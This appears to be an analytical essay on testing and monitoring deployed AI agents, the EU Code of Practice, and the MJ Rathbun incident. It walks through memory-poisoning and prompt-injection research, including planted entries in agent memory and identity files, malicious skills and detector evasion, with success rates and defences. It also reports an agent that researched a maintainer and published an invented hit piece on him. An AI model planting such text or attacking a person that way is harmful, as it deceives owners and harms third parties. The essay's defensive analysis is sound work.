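Monitoring an agent in use covers its deployed configuration on real tasks, without copying the files. It requires access to what the agent is doing and someone to handle the alerts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unsafe, and a monitor catches 9 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. About 100 of its 109 daily alerts will be false, and the owner may soon stop reading them.

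A monitor that only keeps records also detects harm after it has happened. One that can block actions is better, but may lack the information to judge them. To stop the payment in Liang and colleagues' experiment, it would have needed information that nobody had verified the account, or access to the note that had stopped the agent from asking.

Many agents give their owners few ways to monitor them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found that 10 provided detailed traces of the agent's actions and visible reasoning, while another 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. It found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30.

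I would combine all three methods: hostile testing before release, re-testing whenever the main files change, and a monitor that can block the few irreversible actions. Together they would still miss a gradual change in ordinary notes that leads to harm nobody thought to look for.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The most detailed official text on testing agents as deployed is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), which explains how companies can meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art "model elicitation", technical work to bring out everything a model can do or tends to do, so that tests don't underestimate it. The methods it lists include adapting the scaffolding and tools.

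Under the same appendix, companies must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)" when they evaluate a model. They have to consider the AI systems into which they plan to integrate it, as well as systems that already use similar models, if they know about those systems and can't rule out a similar use of their own model. A developer therefore can't ignore a popular program like OpenClaw just because somebody else wrote it.

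The appendix doesn't mention memory, but its "e.g." shows that scaffolding and tools are only examples. A personal agent's expected context surely includes months of notes, so I think a careful developer should read the appendix as covering memory. Still, a developer that tested a model in a clean scaffold with the right tools could plausibly claim to have followed the wording.

Other clauses correspond roughly to the remedies above. For hostile conditions, companies must match the elicitation abilities of relevant "misuse actors". This fits someone seeking help with a weapon better than someone who plants a line in a stranger's agent, though it could cover both. For re-testing, companies must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. One example in the Code is when the model's "integrations into AI systems have changed or will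 change materially". Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. For monitoring, they must keep watching the model inside any AI systems they provide themselves.

These rules apply at the level of the product. A new kind of agent with persistent memory could well count as a material change, but one owner's edit to SOUL.md almost certainly wouldn't. Even the six-month limit is very long for files that can change several times a day.

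A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Code's purpose, further limits the chapter to providers of the most advanced models, "and not AI systems", although these providers should take account of the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The chapter covers systemic risks, which are those large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Companies must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An agent that sends one firm's money to the wrong account would normally fall outside all four.

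The Code is voluntary, but it rests on mandatory duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, which apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These providers must show that they meet the duties, either by signing the Code or by other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Someone who only runs an agent on one of these companies' models has no duty under the chapter to test it.

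### Published tests of whole agents

Few companies have published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards, which report safety tests and their results, for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study later in the paper gives the number as two, but the main findings list these four twice.) They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found published capability benchmark results for nine.

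These figures measure disclosure, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures are from the end of 2025, so they miss anything companies have published since. Even if an agent has its own system card, its developer may have tested it with an empty memory.

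Part of the reason is that often nobody has all three parts of R(w, s, m). Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a service businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model. OpenAI has w, HubSpot has most of s, and the customer supplies the rest of s and much of m. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers risk "false assurance from model-only documentation" in such cases.

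There are signs of better practice among the large developers. In April, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview. An unofficial online summary of the card, *Claude Code*, describes several evaluations set in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has broad access to tools and a networked computer. One of them, on destructive actions, drew on transcripts of real work inside Anthropic. Transcripts are useful because they can preserve the instructions and notes that the agent actually had, which a tester would struggle to invent. But an AI company's engineers probably leave different notes than a small business or a family would.

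The summary also mentions an "auto mode", which adds constraints in the scaffold and substantially reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of reckless actions. If so, testing only the weights would overstate the risk for people who use this mode, though it could understate the risk in other cases.

Guidance on testing agents is still being developed. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, excludes tests of agents from its scope. NAAIMES says that many of the document's practices also apply to these tests, but that testing agents raises further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. It refers readers to other documents on these questions, including one from the US standards institute NIST.

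### The case for testing the bare model

Bare-model tests are easier to compare and repeat than tests of deployed agents. Every model receives the same questions in the same form, so a difference in scores has far fewer possible causes than it would between two agents, which may also differ in their tools, system prompts or saved notes. Another laboratory can send the same prompts later, but it may not be able to recreate an agent's files and the websites the agent visited.

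Tests of the model alone also cover what deployments share. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and they note that this may simplify evaluation because testers can focus on a few models. If training has produced a model that will help with a cyberattack, thousands of agents may inherit the problem. Finding it once in the weights takes much less work than finding it separately in each agent, and a developer can do so before anyone builds an agent on the model.

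Some objections to bare-model tests apply only to certain kinds of test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism of questionnaires leaves aside capability tests. They also don't expect their main points to apply to tests that examine a model's internal workings, though they think these methods are not yet good enough to judge safety rigorously. A bare-model capability result is still useful as a minimum, because the same weights can often do more in a scaffold with better tools.

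But comparable scores help a buyer only if the models keep the same order once deployed. Suppose model A pays 0.2% of the suspicious invoices without checking when tested bare, and model B pays 0.5%. With the memories that real agents have, A pays 3.35% and B pays 0.8%. These numbers are invented too, but a buyer who relied on the bare scores would choose A, which has about four times the risk of B in deployment. Researchers could find out how often this happens by ranking many models by their bare scores, ranking them again inside several real deployments, and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agreed closely, bare-model tests would be a good guide to which model to buy, even though they gave the wrong level of risk. Liang and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point, since the models' order changed between two sets of tasks even when all of them had notes.

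Testers could keep results largely comparable by publishing a standard set of memories, perhaps 50 ordinary and 50 hostile, and running every model with each of them in the same scaffold. Any laboratory could repeat the test, and the results would show how sensitive each model is to the contents of its memory. Developers might train their models to do well on the published memories, so testers would need to keep some unpublished and replace them regularly. The set would also miss the effect of notes a model writes for itself, which testers would have to measure by letting each model build up its own memory first.

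## Attacks that rewrite an agent's files and memories

In the invoice example, the planted line was the most harmful text because somebody wrote it to do damage. In this kind of memory poisoning, the agent saves hostile text, a later session loads it, and the model acts on it. An ordinary prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an email, diverts an agent only while the text is in its input. An attacker who poisons memory has to succeed only once and doesn't need to be present when the harm happens.

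Researchers have run such attacks on several agents, often with high success rates. We can't tell directly from these rates whether the attacks change goals, because an agent that sends money to a thief may have a new goal, a false belief or a rigged tool.

### Poisoning a live agent

Wang and colleagues attacked a working OpenClaw agent with access to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a Mac Mini. Stripe ran in test mode and the researchers controlled every email address, so nobody outside the experiment received anything. Of the 12 harms they chose, six were leaks of private data, such as a passport scan, medical notes or customers' records. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding every recent charge, ending a contract by email or deleting the agent's own workspace.

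They divide what an agent stores into three kinds. Knowledge is what the agent has learned, which OpenClaw keeps in MEMORY.md. Identity is the agent's persona, values and operating rules, along with the owner's profile, which OpenClaw keeps in SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md. Capability consists of skills, which can contain programs as well as instructions.

For each harm, Wang and colleagues tested an agent with clean files, then poisoned one kind of storage and tested it again, usually in a new session. The table shows how often the agent did the harmful thing, averaged over five runs.

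| State of the files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Poisoned identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Poisoned capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

Opus 4.6 resisted best, but even its lowest rate after poisoning is more than three times its rate with clean files.

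An attack counted as a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Refusals, questions and requests for missing details counted as successful defences. This criterion is sensible because a question gives the owner a chance to stop the action, though some owners would approve it. The researchers looked for outside evidence, such as an email arriving at the target address, so they didn't have to trust the agent's own account.

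The prompts that poisoned the memory and identity files reached the agent over Telegram, which owners use to give OpenClaw orders. Wang and colleagues call the sender an attacker but don't explain how an outsider would get messages into that channel. He might steal the owner's phone or persuade the owner to paste in a message. Some agents are easier to approach. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers connected six OpenClaw agents to the chat service Discord, where some shared a server with people besides their owner. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so an outsider who could talk to one could ask it for a change without breaking into anything.

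In half of the 24 knowledge cases, the false information and the harmful request came in the same conversation, so saved memory wasn't involved. Because the halves are equal in size, we can calculate from the published averages that the rate for saved memories is about 79% across the four models, compared with 70% for the single conversations. A false statement was therefore at least as effective when saved in MEMORY.md as when made in the same conversation.

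### What each kind of poison changes

In one of the knowledge attacks, the agent saved a false record that its owner regularly issues refunds in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent paid them all without asking. With clean files, it treated the same request as a serious financial step and asked first. The attack gave it a false belief about the past, which the real refund history would correct.

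In the example of poisoned identity that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, a false entry in USER.md gives the attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. When a message asks the agent to back up its configuration, it uploads the owner's login keys there. Wang and colleagues describe this as changing whom the agent trusts. But the agent is still trying to put the backup where its owner wants it and, much like Otto on his way to 43rd Street, is wrong only about where that is. Poisoned identity should still be the best candidate for a changed goal, because it also covers SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which hold the agent's values and rules.

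Other identity attacks changed values or rules. The published rates pool all 26 identity cases, so we can't tell whether a planted value works as well as a planted address. The models seemed less likely to accept edits to identity files than to MEMORY.md. Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4% of the identity edits and 75.0% of the false MEMORY.md entries, and Wang and colleagues report that models were especially resistant to changing AGENTS.md.

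A poisoned skill can do harm without changing an agent's beliefs or goals. In one case, an agent had a skill for looking up internet addresses. The skill returned the correct answer, but its program also deleted the agent's workspace in the background. The model had called the skill only for the lookup, and deletion was never part of its reasoning.

Fourteen of the capability attacks used a hidden program, while the other 12 put hostile instructions in the skill's documentation, which the model reads. Opus 4.6 carried out the harm in 100% of the cases with programs but only 3.3% of those with text, so its average of 55.4% is far from both rates. The rates for text were much higher for GPT-5.4 (35.0%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (40.0%) and Sonnet 4.5 (75.0%). GPT-5.4 was the only model that resisted the programs much. It carried out the harm in 77.1% of those cases because it sometimes read the programs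 and refused to run them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, not specific to particular models. That is fair for the hidden programs, which most scaffolds would run whichever model they used. It doesn't fit the text in skills, where changing the model moves the success rate from 3.3% to 75.0%.

### Memories planted through documents

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assume an attacker with much less access, who controls only a document, web page or other outside material that the user asks the assistant to read. The attacker can't access the assistant's memory directly or talk to the assistant. The attack works if the assistant saves a false memory about the user and acts on it in a later conversation that no longer contains the material.

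They tested the saving stage with 700 combinations of a document and a planted memory. In 500 of these, the memory was about the assistant's manner or the user's preferences and beliefs, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as how to handle files or run code. They tested the later stages separately by mixing planted memories with harmless ones and starting a new conversation. Half of the new requests were related in subject to the planted memory.

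The table gives the results when the model itself decides what to save. The last column covers related agent tasks in which the planted memory was already in the model's input.

| Model | Saves a planted preference or belief | Saves a planted memory about actions | Acts on a planted memory about actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
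| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The paper's introduction describes 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, but its results show that agents retrieved the memory in 94% to 98% of these tasks. The lower figures measure how often agents acted on the memory after retrieving it.

Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the memories about actions, compared with 97.0% for GPT-5.4. Most of Sonnet's protection comes from not saving these memories, because it acted on 60% of the planted memories once they were in its input. An owner who built up a memory with another model and then switched to Sonnet would miss much of this protection.

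The scaffold also affects how often planted memories are saved. When a separate program chose what to remember, the save rate for GPT-5.4 on planted memories about actions fell from 97.0% to 61.5%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer planted memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it the memory tools and document format of a rival's assistant. Sonnet stayed fairly resistant to planted memories about actions under more permissive arrangements, so the researchers suspect its safety training is part of the reason.

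They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web version of Sonnet 4.6, and 24 produced the planted memory. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so this result is consistent with the 6.5% figure. It shows that such attacks can work on a commercial product, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

Planted memories also have a commercial use. A shop or a software company could profit if thousands of assistants remembered that their users preferred its products. Microsoft's security researchers published a report on this in February 2026, *Manipulating AI memory for profit*. Pulipaka and colleagues cite it as evidence that planted recommendations can corrupt an assistant's memory in realistic settings.

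### Why the rates don't simply multiply

Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the success rate of the whole attack only if each rate is measured on cases that passed the previous stage. Wang and colleagues instead measured the last stage by putting hostile text straight into the files, including text that the model would have refused to save.

In attacks on the identity files, the agent running Opus 4.6 saved the text in 65.4% of cases. When the researchers had loaded the text, the agent acted on it in 60.8% of cases. Multiplying these rates gives 39.8%, but the complete attack succeeded in only 33.1% of cases.

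An invented example shows how this can happen. An attacker tries to plant 100 lines in an agent's files. Half are subtle, so the model usually saves them but often fails to act on them. The other half are blatant, so the model usually refuses to save them but obeys any that do end up in its files.

| Kind of line | Number | Saved | Acted on, if loaded | Saved and then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
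| Subtle | 50 | 45 (90%) | 40% | 18 |
| Blatant | 50 | 20 (40%) | 80% | 16 |
| All | 100 | 65 (65%) | 60% | 34 |

Multiplying the separate rates gives 39%, but only 34 of the 100 lines do harm, because the model tends to keep out the lines that are most effective once loaded. If the 80% and 40% were swapped, so that the subtle lines were also the more effective ones, the separate rates would still be 65% and 60%, but 44 lines would do harm.

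Let *s* be the chance that the agent saves a line and *a* the chance that it acts on that line once it is loaded. The attack's success rate is the average of *s* × *a* over all the lines, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is negative when lines that are easier to plant tend to be less effective. In the table it is −0.05, which lowers the success rate from 39%, the product of the averages, to 34%.

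This can't explain every gap. GPT-5.4 saved 96.2% of the identity edits and acted on 76.2% of those the researchers loaded. Even if it would have acted on all of the 3.8% that it refused to save, the whole attack should have succeeded at least 72.4% of the time (76.2 − 3.8), but the measured rate was 63.1%. Some of the remaining gap may be chance, since this rate varied considerably between runs. The agent may also have saved the text in weaker words than those the researchers loaded.

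Pulipaka and colleagues' results have a similar gap. GPT-5.4's three rates on related agent tasks multiply to about 79%, but the reported end-to-end rates for such tasks range from 3.0% to 66.0% across all the models. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for OpenClaw and Hermes, avoids this problem by following each case through every stage and counting the cases that pass all the stages.

### The same weights in different scaffolds

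Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran one model, GPT-OSS-120B, inside both OpenClaw and Hermes. As in *Hidden in Memory*, the hostile text came in material such as web pages, emails and files. OpenClaw saved it in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. In OpenClaw, 17% of the saved entries affected a later session, compared with 65% in Hermes.

The two rates can be multiplied here because the second covers only entries that the agent saved. Multiplying them for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, with the same model weights in both.

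Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to two design choices. Hermes saves information more freely and puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session. In OpenClaw, the model had to search for the entries. These choices make Hermes easier to poison, but they are also meant to make it better at long projects. The exact figures may not carry over to real use, because the experiment covered only one model and often labeled the hostile text as untrusted.

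A hostile instruction stored in an agent's memory can also affect its later tasks. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems by giving an agent a series of tasks and putting a hostile instruction in something it read during the first one. With the simpler of their two sets of attacks and the model GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs. The agent then carried it out in 8% to 21% of the later tasks, depending on the system.

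In another experiment, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The agent then followed the hostile instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, because the system had more text to choose from when it retrieved memories. With the memory system Letta, which had the highest rate on the same tasks without the conversations, the rate fell to zero. Testing with an empty memory therefore exaggerates the danger, whereas the clean installation in the invented invoice example made the agent look safer than it was in use. Low rates per task can still add up. With the memory system Memora, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

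### How much of this is a change of goal?

Wang and colleagues tested each model on 76 poisoned cases. The 14 hidden programs don't change a goal, and the 24 knowledge attacks mostly change beliefs. A goal might have changed in the other 38 cases, which are the identity attacks and the text in skills. Half is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of cases that changed a goal. The true share is probably a good deal lower, because some of the identity attacks planted only an address or a contact. The researchers invented these cases, so the share among real attacks could be quite different.

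Planted preferences are harder to classify. An assistant with a false memory that its user likes a certain brand may keep recommending that brand across conversations. It may have acquired the goal of promoting the brand, or it may still be trying to give the user what he wants but be wrong about what that is. Otto's forged resolution raised the same difficulty. An attack's success rate doesn't distinguish a new goal from a false belief, so researchers would have to correct the memory and see whether the recommendations stop.

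The planted memories also had fairly narrow effects. Once a memory about actions was in the input, the models Pulipaka and colleagues tested acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks but only 6% to 17% of unrelated ones. The evidence that these memories steer an agent across varied situations is thin, though a goal can also be narrow. Someone who wants to promote a soft drink, for example, has no reason to mention it while fixing a computer program.

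*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested planted rules that add a step to a particular task, such as inviting an extra person whenever the agent creates a calendar event. When the agent was given that task in a new session, the rule caused it to leak private information 55.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code, which ran on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The rule persisted, but it produced only a routine, a fixed response to a fixed cue. It would be better evidence of a goal if an agent that couldn't add the guest found another way to pass on the meeting details.

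Most of what researchers call memory poisoning seems to change what an agent believes or add a rule to its routine. Poisoning can clearly change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. The evidence that it changes goals is much weaker, mainly because few experiments have tried to distinguish a changed goal from a changed belief or an added rule.

### Protecting the files

A simple defence is to stop the agent from changing its files on its own. Wang and colleagues added a paragraph to AGENTS.md telling the agent to show its owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval. Harmful writes to the memory and identity files fell from 87.0% of attempts to 5.0%. But legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a new contact, also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

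Wang and colleagues gave the legitimate and hostile requests the same structure and sent both over the same channel, so the agents had little chance of telling them apart. For example, a request to save a supplier's address looks the same whether the address is the supplier's or a thief's.

The loss of legitimate updates would also be smaller in practice than it looks in the experiment. The agent was supposed to propose each change and wait for approval, but the experiment counted only what it wrote before the owner answered. Wang and colleagues give no figure for updates after approval. The main burden is on the owner's attention, which tends to run out. If an agent proposes ten changes a week, its owner will see about 520 a year, and if only one of those is hostile, many owners would soon approve them without reading.

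The protection was only text, and the models followed it unevenly. Sonnet 4.5 still made 16.8% of the harmful changes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made none. An operator could enforce the rule more strictly by having the scaffold block every save until the owner presses a button.

Even then, the rule would protect only the files. Suppose AGENTS.md tells the agent to follow the rules in a shared online document that a stranger can edit. The stranger can change the agent's rules without the agent writing anything to its own files, and an owner who checks AGENTS.md will find it unchanged. Copying the rules into the workspace would prevent this, but the owner would then have to update them by hand.

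Wang and colleagues also tried adding a skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before any important action. One item is whether the action follows from a specific instruction by the owner. With the checklist, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89.2% to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and from 85.4% to 9.2% for poisoned identity. It was still 63.8% for poisoned skills, because a hidden program runs without the agent going through the checklist.

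These results depended on loading the checklist at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed the skill, the agent didn't open it on its own, and the rates for knowledge and identity were still 71.7% and 76.2%. Perrier and Bennett's distinction between stored and active text applies to defences as well as goals.

### Defences that consider the source

An assistant can be more selective if it knows where text came from. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions telling the assistant not to form memories because of something in an outside document. They checked two versions of these instructions to see whether assistants still saved what users directly asked them to save, and all the models reliably did. File protection could not rely on the source of the text, because everything arrived on the owner's channel.

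The instructions worked better on some models than others. With a warning and special markers around outside text, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost none of the planted preferences and beliefs, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 68.2% of them. Attackers can also adapt their text to the defence. Under another set of instructions, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the planted memories before attackers did this and 64.6% after.

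Detectors made for ordinary prompt injection catch only some poisoning attempts. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 68% of the attempts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. False beliefs are therefore harder to keep out than commands, though evidence can correct them later.

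In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found the same pattern with simulated office assistants that read emails and calendar invitations. When they asked an OpenAI model to look for attacks, it flagged 85% of the planted texts with an authoritative tone but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted texts, and the attacks changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

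Torres and colleagues' own defence checks text twice. Before the assistant saves anything, a language model scores it on points such as who sent it, whether it contradicts other memories and whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. When the assistant later retrieves memories, another check removes any that give orders or make doubtful claims on behalf of an untrusted source. Against the strictest version, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the models, and 20% with the small Llama 3.1 8B.

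The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. In Torres and colleagues' test, which simulated a working week, one measure of answer quality typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the memory system they describe in most detail. The small Llama model did worse because it also blocked legitimate memories. But the attackers in this experiment didn't know about the defence. Such knowledge raised the rate for Kimi K2.6 tenfold in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, so 12% probably understates the rate for a determined attacker.

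### Removing planted text

Defences that stop an agent from saving hostile text don't help once the text is in memory. Huang and colleagues placed a safety reminder before and after each of the user's requests. In attacks on the agent's calendar, the agent then saved hostile rules from images and PDF files only 0% to 7% of the time, though the reminder was less effective for plain text. For rules already in memory, they used a reminder to get confirmation before disclosing anything because of a stored rule. The attack still succeeded 96.7% of the time on Claude Code, the same rate as without the reminder, and on OpenClaw its success rate fell from 97.8% to 96.7%.

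Waiting for a planted rule to fade isn't reliable either. After five harmless tasks, the email rule's success rate on OpenClaw had dropped from 36.7% to 10.0%, but the calendar rule's success rate on Claude Code had dropped only from 96.7% to 93.3%.

Someone therefore has to find and delete the planted text, which may exist in more than one copy. When an agent follows a planted instruction, it may record what it did as a new memory. In the simpler of Yang and colleagues' attacks, among sessions that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved some of it from entries written or altered after the original attack. Deleting only the first entry would have left these in place.

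Wiping the whole memory would remove every copy of the planted content, along with everything useful the agent had learned. In *MemSecBench*, a repair succeeds only if it removes or neutralises the planted content and keeps all the harmless memories that the test requires. Dash and colleagues recommend that scaffolds record where each entry came from. An owner who discovers a hostile web page could then remove what the agent saved from it. The scaffold would also have to track later notes that drew on those entries, because a simple record would list the agent as their source.

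## The MJ Rathbun incident and the agent's personality file

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh by name online. Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews contributions to matplotlib, a free Python charting library that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Nobody has produced a record of where each line of the agent's personality file came from.

The agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to offer matplotlib a small change meant to make the library faster. Willison (2026) reports that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up the task to give new programmers practice, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the change himself. Matplotlib also requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution, so he closed the agent's request. The maintainers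 later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

The agent replied in the same thread with a link to a post on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back" and "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised and kept offering code to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

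Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own timed reminders, and blog frequently about its work. Their messages to it were mostly short, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Shambaugh quotes the operator as writing "I did tell it what to say", almost certainly with a "not" missing. The operator says that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the operator has since deleted the virtual machine and the server that the agent ran on.

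### Where the lines came from

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. Much of it resembles text by OpenClaw's developers, either the default file or the prompt that owners can paste in to get a bolder personality.

| Line in MJ Rathbun's file | Closest known source |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Takes the place of the default's "You're becoming someone" |
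| "Have strong opinions" | The default's "Have opinions", made stronger in OpenClaw's prompt |
| "Be resourceful" | The default |
| "Brevity is mandatory", "Call things out", "Swear when it lands" | OpenClaw's prompt |
| "Don't stand down" | None known |
| "Champion Free Speech" | None known |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | The default |

The personality file closely matches the prompt OpenClaw suggests, with the same two examples of swearing and the same preference for charm over cruelty. The prompt was in OpenClaw's documentation by May 2026. If it was already there in early February, the operator may have pasted it into the file. Otherwise, both texts may come from an earlier source.

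"Don't stand down" is the instruction most directly relevant to the attack. It tells the agent not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and to push back when necessary, if it is right. In its post, the agent insisted that nothing was wrong with the code and that Shambaugh had rejected it out of prejudice, so it would have seemed to the agent that it was right. "Champion Free Speech" could encourage publishing, but it doesn't mention attacking anyone. "Call things out" is mainly about warning the agent's own user before the user makes a mistake.

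Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file also tells the agent not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private material, then adds that "everything else is fair game". A sensible reader would take the first instruction to rule out the attack, a public post about a volunteer's supposed insecurities. The agent therefore had conflicting instructions in its input, and the weights must have helped determine which ones it followed.

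MJ Rathbun's file has no caution about public or external actions, and that omission may matter as much. Copies of OpenClaw's default file from May and July 2026 include one. If the default already had it when the operator set up the agent, either the operator or the agent removed it.

Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It uses plain English and never asks the agent to harm anyone, whereas people who want a model to misbehave often use elaborate tricks to get around its training, such as layered role-play or strings of odd characters.

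The personality file also never tells the agent to contribute to open-source projects. That goal came from the operator's instructions and the reminders the agent managed for itself. The operator had also told it to blog about its dealings on GitHub, so writing a post about a rejected contribution was part of its normal work. The personality file can help explain why the post was hostile.

### Who wrote the attack

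Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent.

There is good evidence that software wrote the attack post. GitHub records show the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the post about eight hours in. The agent's posts came too quickly for a person to have done the research by hand, and they have the invented facts and heavy formatting typical of AI text. They also use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has the curly kind that a word processor inserts.

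As evidence for a human impostor, Shambaugh notes that no agent was known to have done this before, and that an early study from Tsinghua University attributed about 54% of activity on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, to people posing as bots. The Moltbook figure is a poor guide to GitHub, where a person posing as an agent would have had to keep up a plausible stream of code for more than two days.

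Most of this evidence doesn't help determine whether the agent acted alone or the operator directed it. If the operator had sent one message telling the agent to hit back, the agent could still have done the research, written at the same speed and posted through the same account. If the impostor explanation were ruled out, Shambaugh's odds would be about 79% that the agent acted alone and 21% that the operator directed it.

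As evidence that the agent acted alone, Shambaugh points out that it apologised and made no further attacks, which doesn't look like the work of someone trying to cause trouble. Nobody took the post down after the apology, which suggests that the operator wasn't paying attention. The agent also wrote on GitHub that it had received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident. Shambaugh gives this comment little weight because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance.

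Several points support the view that the operator was involved. The only account of what happened inside the agent comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has reason to play down their part. They could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and they waited six days to come forward. Someone also had a chance to profit, because a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists were behind it.

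Moving from even odds to 75 against 20 requires evidence that is almost four times as likely if the agent acted alone. Little of the evidence is that strong. His estimate seems to depend more on a reasonable expectation about how people use OpenClaw, since much of its appeal is that they can leave an agent to run by itself.

The three explanations also leave out a likely mixture. The operator says that when the agent reported GitHub comments, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". If they sent this after hearing about Shambaugh's rejection, they knew about the dispute and left the agent to handle it, without ordering an attack. Liang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the agent could instead have saved an earlier reply like this as general permission and never reported the rejection.

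### A combative file or a drifting one

If the agent acted alone, Shambaugh sees two ways its file could have ended up with the text it had, though he doesn't divide his 75% between them. The operator may have written the file much as published, in which case the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness. Or the agent may have rewritten the file gradually, with each edit influencing the next. Shambaugh calls this a random walk, steered by the file's starting text and by what the agent encounters.

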